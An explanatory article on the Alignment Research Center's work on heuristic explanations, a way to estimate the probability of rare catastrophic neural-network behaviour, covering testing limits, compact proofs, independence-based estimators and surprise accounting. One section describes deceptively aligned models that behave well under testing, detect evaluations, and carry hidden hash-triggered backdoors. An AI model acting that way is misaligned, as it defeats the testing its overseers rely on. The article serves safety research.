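# Whether heuristic explanations of neural networks can be small enough to give worst-case safety bounds

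## Rare catastrophes and why testing cannot bound them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network does well on its examples. Training improves average performance but gives developers much weaker control over what the network does once in a million or a billion runs, and some behaviours are so harmful that even one occurrence is unacceptable. A heuristic explanation is a formal description of a network's structure, proposed as a tool for estimating how often such behaviours occur. An algorithm called the estimator computes a probability from the network and the description. It neither extrapolates from runs on random inputs nor proves its answer. It is still unknown whether such explanations can be small enough to find and use, and good enough to bound the probability of catastrophic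 behaviour.

Most of the work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page. In August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he had come back as executive director, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice president of research. ARC's research is mostly theoretical. Its researchers reject an algorithm once they can think of a plausible way it would eventually fail, and they accept that this may make them miss strategies that would work on realistic networks.

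An earlier ARC project, eliciting latent knowledge, studied how to get a model to report what it represents internally, for example that a burglar has tampered with the camera whose footage the model predicts. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports difficulty translating that project into experiments on current models. Estimating the probability of a rare event is a more concrete goal because that probability has an exact definition.

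### The quantity to estimate

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant, M, which takes a project description x and returns a suggested action, M(x). Its users want help with many projects, without it ever suggesting an action that results in large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth, and not for lesser harms such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

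A second program, the catastrophe detector C, takes the suggested action and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. C might itself be an AI system, weaker than M but more trusted and with more time to investigate, and it would make mistakes. The remaining ingredient is D, a probability distribution over project descriptions. The quantity wanted is

p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

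ARC assumes that running C is practical during training but not on every output afterwards, so developers can't simply use it to block every bad suggestion. ARC adds that blocking an action could itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe fallback.

The formalism can cover events that sound too vague for mathematics. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which names the task of estimating p when p is too small for ordinary sampling to detect, gives the example of "M writes buggy code". One can define this as the event that another language model, asked whether M's code contains bugs, ends its response with yes.

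### What clean tests show

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw n inputs from D, run M on each, and take the fraction that C flags. The standard error of that fraction, its typical distance from the truth, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Estimating the probability p of a failure from the fraction of test runs that fail works very well when failures are common. If p is one half, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.005. When failures are rare, the absolute error is smaller, but it is much larger than p itself. If p is one in a billion, the standard error from 10,000 runs is over 300 times p, and the tester will almost always see no failures and estimate p as zero.

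Zero failures still provide some information about the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n when n is large. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial; *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events does not show that the treatment is harmless.

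Suppose the engineering assistant passes 10,000 tests without a catastrophic suggestion. The upper limit on p is then 0.0003. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 catastrophes. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests cannot distinguish a rate of zero from one at the limit. Lowering the limit to one expected catastrophe in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a catastrophic suggestion.

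The gap arises because models are used far more often than they are tested. A model with a constant failure rate of one in a billion would have about a 99.999% chance of passing 10,000 tests, but a 63% chance of failing at least once in a billion uses. This calculation also assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the uses, which favors the tester.

### Searching for bad inputs

Instead of sampling inputs at random, developers can use adversarial training. A red team (people or programs playing the attacker) searches for inputs on which M behaves catastrophically, and the developers train M until those inputs no longer have that effect. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this as two opposing processes, one adjusting D to increase p while the other adjusts M to reduce it.

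Adversarial training needs the red team to find inputs that cause failures. Ordinary users may enter inputs that the red team never considered. Attackers may spend more effort than the red team did, and users often find ways around a system's safeguards soon after its release. Other failures may occur only on inputs that no feasible search would find. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, turns any input into a 256-bit string, and finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible. Suppose a network misbehaved only when the hash of its input matched one particular string. A red team would never trigger the misbehavior, but someone who could see the rule in the weights could treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of misbehavior at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

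That number is small enough to ignore when inputs are random. But whoever planted the rule might have started from an input that triggers it, and could supply that input at will. ARC cares about the probability of events that no random user would ever run into because an event that is astronomically rare under D can be certain when someone chooses the input deliberately.

In practice, though, search works fairly well. When ARC compared methods for estimating the probability of a rare output from small language models, methods that concentrated on inputs likely to cause that output beat those that modelled the network's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. The case against relying on search therefore rests on constructed examples like the hash function, and on what more capable systems might do to avoid discovery.

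### Models that behave well only when tested

ARC calls a system deceptively aligned if it is "a malign system pretending to be benign". Such a system would avoid catastrophic actions during training and take them later, when they would have real effects. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives a toy example in which the model works out on every input whether the year is 2032 yet. It does exactly what its developers want until it finds that 2032 has arrived, then does something completely different.

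Testers could feed this model newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice that the articles do not fit together and infer that it is being tested. Even ten billion clean results would then bound the failure rate only on inputs that look to the model like the present or like a test. The 3/n rule would still hold for the distribution the testers sampled, but it would not bound the failure rate on real inputs from 2032. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that AI systems already know when they are under evaluation.

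Rare failures also matter because they might reveal a deceptive model. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will probably mistake one for real use occasionally, and it would then act catastrophically in front of the testers. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so ARC argues that a system is very unlikely to take one by accident, and that a deceptive model's failure rate should be far higher than a benign model's even if both are tiny. If so, the estimate of p need not be precise, as long as it can show that the model would cause harm on purpose under some conditions.

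I find... 

(Correction: the stray words "I find..." just above are a drafting slip and should be deleted.)

The argument requires the distribution D to assign some probability to inputs that would fool the model. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers cannot fake convincingly. If they do not know who will be president in 2032, they can fill in the name at random, do the same for other details, and hope that some combination would fool the model. They do not have to find that combination, because the estimator works on the whole distribution. ARC concedes that this will not catch every case, since a model's harmful behaviour might be triggered only by an input that testers cannot produce.

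### What knowledge of structure could add

Suppose we inspect the 2032 model and find three internal checks, one on the president's name and two on other details, and the harmful branch runs only when all three pass. *Competing with sampling* gives numbers for a case with this structure. If each condition holds with probability one in a million and the three are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

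The estimate avoids an enormous amount of testing only because it assumes the three checks are independent. If one hidden feature switched on all three together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A heuristic explanation would have to include that shared feature for the estimate to be right.

### Three meanings of "bound"

ARC's hope depends on a worst-case bound, which is an upper limit on catastrophic behaviour meant to hold even if the failures are rare, hidden or deliberately timed. This definition could cover quite different guarantees.

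A proof that C(M(x)) = 0 for every input x would hold whatever the input distribution. Formal verification aims for such guarantees, but ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks.

If a network is tested on n inputs drawn independently from a distribution D and none causes a catastrophe, then with 95% confidence the probability p that an input from D causes one is at most about 3/n. This limit applies only to D, and catastrophic inputs may still exist if D rarely produces them.

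A conditional bound is a limit on p that holds only if certain assumptions are true, for example that the explanation has missed no important structure. If the assumptions are false, the true value of p can exceed the limit by any factor, as in the example of the three checks.

Heuristic explanations could supply a conditional bound. ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, given an explanation at most proportional to the network in size, an estimator that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well as sampling in the same time. The version meant for trained networks claims this accuracy only on average over the randomness of training, and does not require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. This is weaker than a proof, although *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the research, describes the goal as "worst-case certified" alignment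 methods, which readers could easily take to mean proof.

### The argument in five steps

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of its researchers, describes the intended use. Developers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, convert that structure into an explanation, use the explanation to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. This can give a useful worst-case bound only if five conditions hold.

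1. An explanation of manageable size exists. "Manageable" does not mean readable: ARC allows the explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a human.
2. Developers can find it at about the cost of training the network. ARC would accept a doubling of the total cost.
3. Estimates made from it are accurate for very rare events. Merely matching 10,000 random samples would not help with a one-in-a-billion failure, so the estimator has to do much better than sampling on trained networks.
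4. Hidden or adversarial structure does not defeat the estimator.
5. The resulting number deserves enough trust that someone could decide whether to deploy a model on the strength of it.

The argument fails if any step fails, and ARC's leadership does not claim that success is likely. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

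There are three main objections to the programme. First, some of a network's behaviour may have no compact explanation. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* acknowledges that some weights may have no explanation beyond being tuned to match an empirical average. Second, cryptographic techniques might disguise a network's workings so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished weights could recover them. Third, an explanation that omits a critical mechanism could produce a falsely low estimate of risk, and the error would not be visible from the estimate alone.

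## Why proofs fail for large networks and what heuristic explanations assume instead

A formal proof could not understate a risk by leaving out a critical mechanism, because an argument with that gap would not be a proof. When a network has finitely many possible inputs, we can in principle always prove facts about its behaviour by running it on every input. For a language model, this would take far too long. A usable proof would have to use knowledge of how the network computes its answers to cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

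*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested how much such knowledge can shorten a proof. ARC funded the project.

### Proofs about a very small network

The team trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each began training from a different random starting point and had one layer and one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number in the sequence gets. On average, the transformers gave the right answer on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

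The researchers analyzed the networks' weights to work out how they do this. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a 13 gets about 40 times as much as a 10. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they get, so the network almost always outputs the largest.

Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof. Each consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a general argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

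The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A much shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. It relies on a theorem about this type of network: the network is right on an input if it is right on all such sequences that can be built from that input while keeping its largest and last numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so this is called the cubic proof. Sub-cubic proofs are too short to go through every combination of three values, so they group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. Some also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and bound the error.

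| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on one approximation error | about 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points, although the networks and their actual accuracy stay the same.

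The "mean+diff" trick shows one way a proof's bound becomes loose. Suppose a proof needs a lower bound on the sum of 10y and −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always zero. But a proof that minimizes each term separately gets 0 and −10, for a bound of −10, because it allows y to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The trick moves the part of the second term that depends on y into the first, where it cancels. In the transformers, this kind of rearrangement doubled the guaranteed accuracy at about the same proof length.

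These are the best bounds found so far in this work, and better ones may exist. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they studied only single-layer networks on one toy task. The experiment therefore can't establish that large networks have no short proofs, but it does make one obstacle easy to see.

### Interactions that don't matter but still need a bound

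The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying several matrices together. The product's largest component is about 620 times the size of the next one, so keeping only the largest loses almost nothing. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix first. Each simplification introduces a small error. When Gross and colleagues allowed for the worst way these errors could combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

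Suppose we add up 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be around 100 in size. A proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10,000, which is 100 times larger. If every layer of a network loosened the bound by that same factor, three layers would loosen it by a factor of a million.

To do better, the proof would have to show that the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues found no way to show this without multiplying out the matrices, and they speculate that in many networks there is no short, humanly understandable reason why errors don't accumulate.

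According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. For example, an image network might have a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron. A proof that the later neuron responds to curves would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels the signal. Researchers who study such circuits assume that there is no such neuron until somebody finds one.

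Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they try to prove that something has no pattern. Almost everyone expects one tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. Cryptographers likewise treat the outputs of good hash functions as random without a proof that they behave that way.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) suspect that many such facts are true but have no proof. They imagine a complicated function that returns 0 or 1 with no visible pattern, and the claim that for every n above 100, more than 1% of its first n outputs are ones. The claim is almost certainly true, but a proof would have to use some structure in the function, and there is none. They also discuss balls bouncing around a frictionless billiard table. It is easy to estimate how quickly the balls spread out, but the estimate would fail badly in a physical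 system where complex life developed. Proving such an estimate would therefore require proving that life is rare in the system.

ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. This is a judgement supported by one small experiment and some strong analogies. Gross and colleagues are less categorical, but they too suggest replacing worst-case limits on the errors with estimates of how the errors typically behave.

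### Independence as the default

Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose to assume what a proof would have to establish. Write E[X] for the average value of a quantity X. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, their rule is to estimate

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

This rule, the presumption of independence, treats X and Y as uncorrelated until someone points out a reason they are correlated, and then the estimate changes. The mathematician Terence Tao is credited with stating it in essentially this form in 2012.

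Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, or about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Other considerations lower the estimate. Together, all the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%, and the result agrees well with actual counts.

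A heuristic explanation of a neural network would serve the same purpose as these corrections. It would describe structure in the weights, and the estimator would treat everything else as unrelated.

Heuristic estimation is a different kind of inference from testing. Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis based mostly on work at ARC, describes an estimator for the average output of a circuit that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. With no other information, the estimate is one half. Suppose the circuit has 20 input bits and returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A statistician would expect the average to be close to 1. Wu's estimator would count those 100 outputs as known and keep the estimate for the other 1,048,476 at one half, which gives an average of about 0.50005. The tests are strong evidence that something makes the circuit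 return 1, but they don't identify the cause, and the estimate for untested inputs changes only when the cause is supplied to the estimator.

### Carrying estimates through the layers

The estimator turns the rule into an algorithm by applying it one step at a time, from a network's inputs to its output. How well this works depends on how much information the estimator tracks along the way.

Consider a network with a single input z, which follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first layer has two units, a = ReLU(z) and b = ReLU(−z), and the output is ReLU(a − b). Since a − b always equals z, the output is ReLU(z), and its true average is 0.399.

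*Mean propagation* keeps only an estimated average for each unit and ignores how z varies. The input has mean 0 and ReLU(0) = 0, so the method estimates 0 for a, b and the output.

*Covariance propagation* also keeps each unit's variance and the covariance of each pair, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. At every layer it treats the units as jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve in several dimensions. For a Gaussian quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after a ReLU is

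μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives a and b an average of 0.399 each. Their variances are 0.341.

If the estimator treats a and b as independent, the variance of a − b is 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, and the estimated output is 0.329. But a and b are never both positive, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399², or −0.159. Including this covariance raises the variance of a − b to 1 and the estimated output to 0.399, which is exactly right.

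Here a heuristic explanation could be a single instruction to track the covariance between a and b. A network with n units has about n²/2 pairs of units, too many to track if n is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore let the explanation list the pairs that matter, and they set the covariance of every other pair to zero.

Covariance propagation can still go wrong because real activations are not Gaussian. Suppose the output is ReLU(a + b) instead. Since a + b is the absolute value of z, it is never negative, so the final ReLU does nothing and the true average is 0.798. Covariance propagation gets the mean and variance of a + b right, but it then treats a + b as Gaussian. A Gaussian with that mean and variance is negative about 9% of the time, and the ReLU turns those negative values into zeros, which raises the estimate to 0.824.

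*Cumulant propagation* extends the method to groups of three or more quantities. The joint cumulant of a group, written κ, is the part of their relationship that smaller groups do not account for. For three quantities,

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X,Y)E[Z] + Cov(X,Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y,Z)E[X] + κ(X,Y,Z).

Mean propagation uses only the first term on the right. Covariance propagation adds the next three, and cumulant propagation can also add the last. Similar formulas exist for larger groups. The estimator treats any cumulant not listed in the explanation as zero. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants kept improving their estimates but took more computation.

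### Three checks with one cause

For the model with three internal checks, assuming that the checks were independent gave a probability of harm of 10⁻¹⁸, but a common cause would make it 10⁻⁶. Tracking covariances accounts for only part of that difference. Let X, Y and Z each equal 1 when the corresponding check passes and 0 otherwise, so that the average of XYZ is the probability of harm.

If the three checks always pass together, each pair has a covariance of almost exactly 10⁻⁶. An estimator that uses all three covariances but not the three-way cumulant puts the probability that all three checks pass at about 3 × 10⁻¹². This is more than 300,000 times too low, even though the covariances are correct. Including the three-way cumulant raises the estimate to the correct value of 10⁻⁶.

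Tracking every group of three units would take a lot of computation, since a layer of 1,000 units contains about 166 million such groups. A better explanation would be that the three checks are all copies of one hidden feature. The estimator could then count that feature once. Christiano and colleagues describe the same kind of revision for a circuit that outputs 1 only if k apparently unrelated values, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, are all 1. The default estimate is 2⁻ᵏ, but it roughly doubles if someone shows that two of the values almost always agree.

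Checks that share a cause are probably common. In the real 2032, for example, the president's name, the dates in the newspapers and the prices in the shops would all indicate the same year. With ten such checks instead of three, presuming independence would give an estimate of 10⁻⁶⁰, even if the true probability were still one in a million.

### Estimating the accuracy of a similar transformer

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to a transformer much like the ones in the proof experiment. The network picks the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. Wu estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability it assigns to the correct answer.

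Wu's estimator represents each uncertain quantity by ten averages, one for each tenth of its values from lowest to highest. It first fixes which number is the correct answer, then calculates the distribution of the attention scores almost exactly. To find the share of attention that goes to the largest number, it treats the scores of the competing numbers as independent of each other. It makes a similar assumption when it adds up the contributions to each possible output. Finally, it averages over all possible correct answers. The calculation took about three seconds on Wu's computer.

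The estimate was 0.99992, and the true soft accuracy was 0.99990. The cubic proof guaranteed 95.31% accuracy for networks that were 99.92% accurate. The comparison is loose, because Wu's network took ten inputs instead of four, he excluded repeated numbers, and he measured accuracy differently. But ARC describes his explanation as roughly following the cubic proof, with approximations of the error terms in place of worst-case limits, and the gap from the true accuracy shrinks from more than four percentage points to 0.002.

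Wu also tested the estimator on 100 damaged copies of the network, made by adding random noise to every weight. It overestimated their soft accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Even on the undamaged network, it underestimated the probability of wrong answers by about a fifth (0.00008 instead of 0.00010). Both errors make the networks look more accurate than they are. Some of the error may come from using only ten numbers for each quantity, since using more numbers consistently lowered the estimate.

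It is also unclear whether this is a good explanation by ARC's standard, surprise accounting, which counts an explanation's complexity against it. Wu strongly suspected that his was too complex to meet that standard.

### What the estimate gives up

The cubic proof's figure of 95.31% is far from the true value but is certain to err on the safe side, whereas a heuristic estimate can err in either direction.

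Wu's thesis uses the number of valid Sudoku grids as an example of a quantity whose estimate is much too low. A grid is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Treating these 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003. Starting from grids whose boxes are already correct, and treating the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

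Much of the remaining error comes from counting redundant conditions. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows running through them are correct, the third must be too. The same is true of columns in three stacked boxes. Counting only the 12 necessary row and column conditions, instead of all 18, multiplies the estimate by about 2 × 10¹⁵, to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is still more than 200 times too low.

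Estimates can also be too high. Christiano and colleagues describe a small circuit with three input bits in which two gates share an input. An estimator that treats all gates as independent gives a 30/64 chance that the circuit outputs 1, but the true chance is 2/8.

A correct argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator's guess for their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is +1, so the guess rises to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chose which facts to point out could mislead the estimator this way on purpose.

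Cumulant propagation can give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If the explanation does not list the covariance between X and Z, the method sets it to zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² at −1.2, though a square can't be negative. Guessing 0.81 for the missing covariance fixes this case, but for larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential increase in computing time. They also list six properties that a sensible estimator should have, such as respecting proofs, and know of none that has all six.

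An estimator may also be completely confident and wrong. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the presumption of independence predicts about three with numbers up to a million, and gives a probability of 1 that at least one exists. Mathematicians found that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. Taking this into account changes the estimate from 1 to 0. The original estimate treated the cubes as if they were randomly distributed and didn't account for the possibility of an undiscovered pattern.

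## How the size of an explanation is measured

One fact about cubes was enough to correct that estimate. Explaining a large neural network may take billions of such facts, and people who disagree about whether the explanation would be "small" are often comparing it to different things.

### Small compared with what

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, usually want an explanation that a person can read, but ARC does not. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early account of ARC's plan, calls finding a readable explanation a much higher bar than finding any explanation at all.

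The same post considers a more modest hope, that an explanation has fewer parameters than the network. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, an explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together could then have up to 175 billion parameters. A computer could search for an explanation that size, even though it would be too long for anyone to read.

ARC rejected this hope because of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But a regularity in what happens on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits, and others might depend on much larger patterns. Explanations can therefore be longer than the thing they explain, with no fixed limit on how much longer.

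The matching sampling principle instead requires an explanation's size to be at most proportional to the network's, so an explanation twice the network's size could meet the requirement.

The loosest standard compares the size of an explanation with the number of possible inputs. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, while a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A trillion-parameter explanation of a trillion-parameter network is therefore tiny compared with a list of what the network does on every input, even though it is no shorter than the network and far too long for a person to read.

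### Length and running time

Explanations need a limit on the time it takes to use them, as well as on their length. With a limit on length alone, "Run the network on every input and count the catastrophes" would be allowed because it fits on one line, even though no computer could finish the job.

Length and time are easy to confuse because Gross and colleagues measured the length of their proofs in arithmetic operations, so a "short" proof in their experiment is a fast one. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that interpretability can be thought of as compressing explanations of large models, and that proofs can measure how much compression it achieves. ARC distinguishes length from time, and the matching sampling principle sets a separate limit on each.

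This means the explanation can leave out information that the estimator has time to compute. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. Those ten bits have 1,024 possible settings, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of them, or about 502 instead of the expected 512. That is well within the normal range for 1,024 coin flips, so the deviation needs no explanation. The explanation records only that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator then runs the circuit on the 1,024 settings and counts how many give 1.

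ARC's early answer for the Game of Life was similar. If a pattern of cells appears often enough on a random grid to affect the average, a search should also find it in the time the simulation takes.

This division of labour has since become more prominent in ARC's plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubted that any method could decide which of a network's many details are worth explaining. ARC replied in 2026 that it now imagines a family of estimators with different computing budgets. The explanation would cover the structure the network learned, and an estimator with a larger budget would handle more of the unstructured detail by calculation.

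### Surprise accounting

A short explanation may also leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. ARC's surprise accounting therefore adds the two together:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of an explanation and the surprise of the network's behaviour given that explanation are both measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. The surprise of the explanation counts how many things must be true of the network, without a reason already given, for the explanation to fit it. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. ARC compares these two quantities to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, although length and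 tightness do not share a unit.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It has two halves of seven gates each, which read the same eight inputs, and a final gate that combines their results. Every gate is either an AND, which outputs TRUE only if both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. Any wire into a gate may carry a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, even though the arrangement looks random.

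With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a fair coin flip. The chance that all of them are TRUE is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Now suppose someone notices that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE output now has a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of 0.415 bits. Over 256 inputs this comes to 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

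The NOTs also follow a pattern. The top half has 15 wires, including the one to the final gate, and each has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs closest to the inputs, exactly one wire carries a NOT, while in each of the other seven, either both wires do or neither does. Checking the 15 pairs takes 15 bits, which brings the size of the explanation to 16 bits.

Because of this pattern, the two halves start with exactly opposite signals, a correlation of −1. At each layer, the outputs of two corresponding gates stay opposite if the gates are of different kinds, and their correlation averages out to zero if the gates are of the same kind. If the kinds are random, the correlation halves at every layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which happens less often when the inputs tend to disagree, so the probability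 of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. This leaves 91.17 bits unexplained and brings the total to 107.17 bits.

The last step is to notice that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates, and completes the explanation. By De Morgan's law, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

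| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOTs as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of ANDs and ORs as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so on its own the pattern looks almost useless. Adding seven more bits to the explanation then removes the remaining 91. A search that kept only observations with a large immediate saving would have stopped at the OR gate.

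### What the bits depend on

The final gate adds 1 bit only because ARC assumed that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If ARC had assumed that all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, identifying the OR would have taken 4 bits. ARC calls the assumed set of alternatives a reference class. In replies to readers, ARC conceded that the choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary, and that this was an unresolved obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. A trained network has no obvious reference class, so two people could reach different totals for the same explanation.

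Surprise accounting is used to explain why a given circuit behaves as it does, whereas the minimum description length principle is a standard method for choosing between models of a dataset. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* describes the best model under this principle as the one with the smallest sum of its own complexity and the uncertainty it leaves about the data. If a circuit outputs TRUE for each of 256 inputs, applying the principle would mean replacing it with a different circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That would not help with safety, because developers need to know about the network they are going to deploy.

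### From common behaviour to rare failures

Developers can run an eight-input circuit on all 256 possible inputs, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. They would have to start from a claim that sampling can support, such as that catastrophes happen less than once in a million runs. ARC suggests looking for the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise, then using it to calculate the actual probability of a catastrophe.

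Suppose testers had established only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, which allows at most two exceptions. Without an explanation, that fact would have a surprise of about 241 bits. ARC expects the 23-bit explanation would probably remain the best. That explanation shows there are no exceptions, so here an explanation of what usually happens also covers the cases nobody tested.

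Surprise accounting works less well when there are exceptions. If some extra gates made the circuit output FALSE on one input, the claim about 99% of inputs would still be true. Describing those gates would add bits to the explanation and save none, so the explanation with the lowest total would leave them out. A rare catastrophic mechanism in a network poses the same difficulty. ARC proposes to explain the network's general behaviour first, then adjust the explanation using an objective that concentrates on rare events. It has also considered objectives other than surprise accounting for this purpose.

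### When to stop looking

An explanation with a total surprise of 23 bits might still be missing something. ARC tests for this by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. For instance, picking the best of 1,024 random candidates applies about 10 bits of optimization. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

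The circuit passes this test. Its designer chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, using 21 coin flips, then worked out the bottom half from the top half and joined them with an OR. A circuit of this shape involves 45 such choices, one for each of 15 gates and 30 wires, so the construction fixed the other 24. The output would still be TRUE with a NOT on both wires into the final gate, so one of the 24 doesn't matter and 23 remain.

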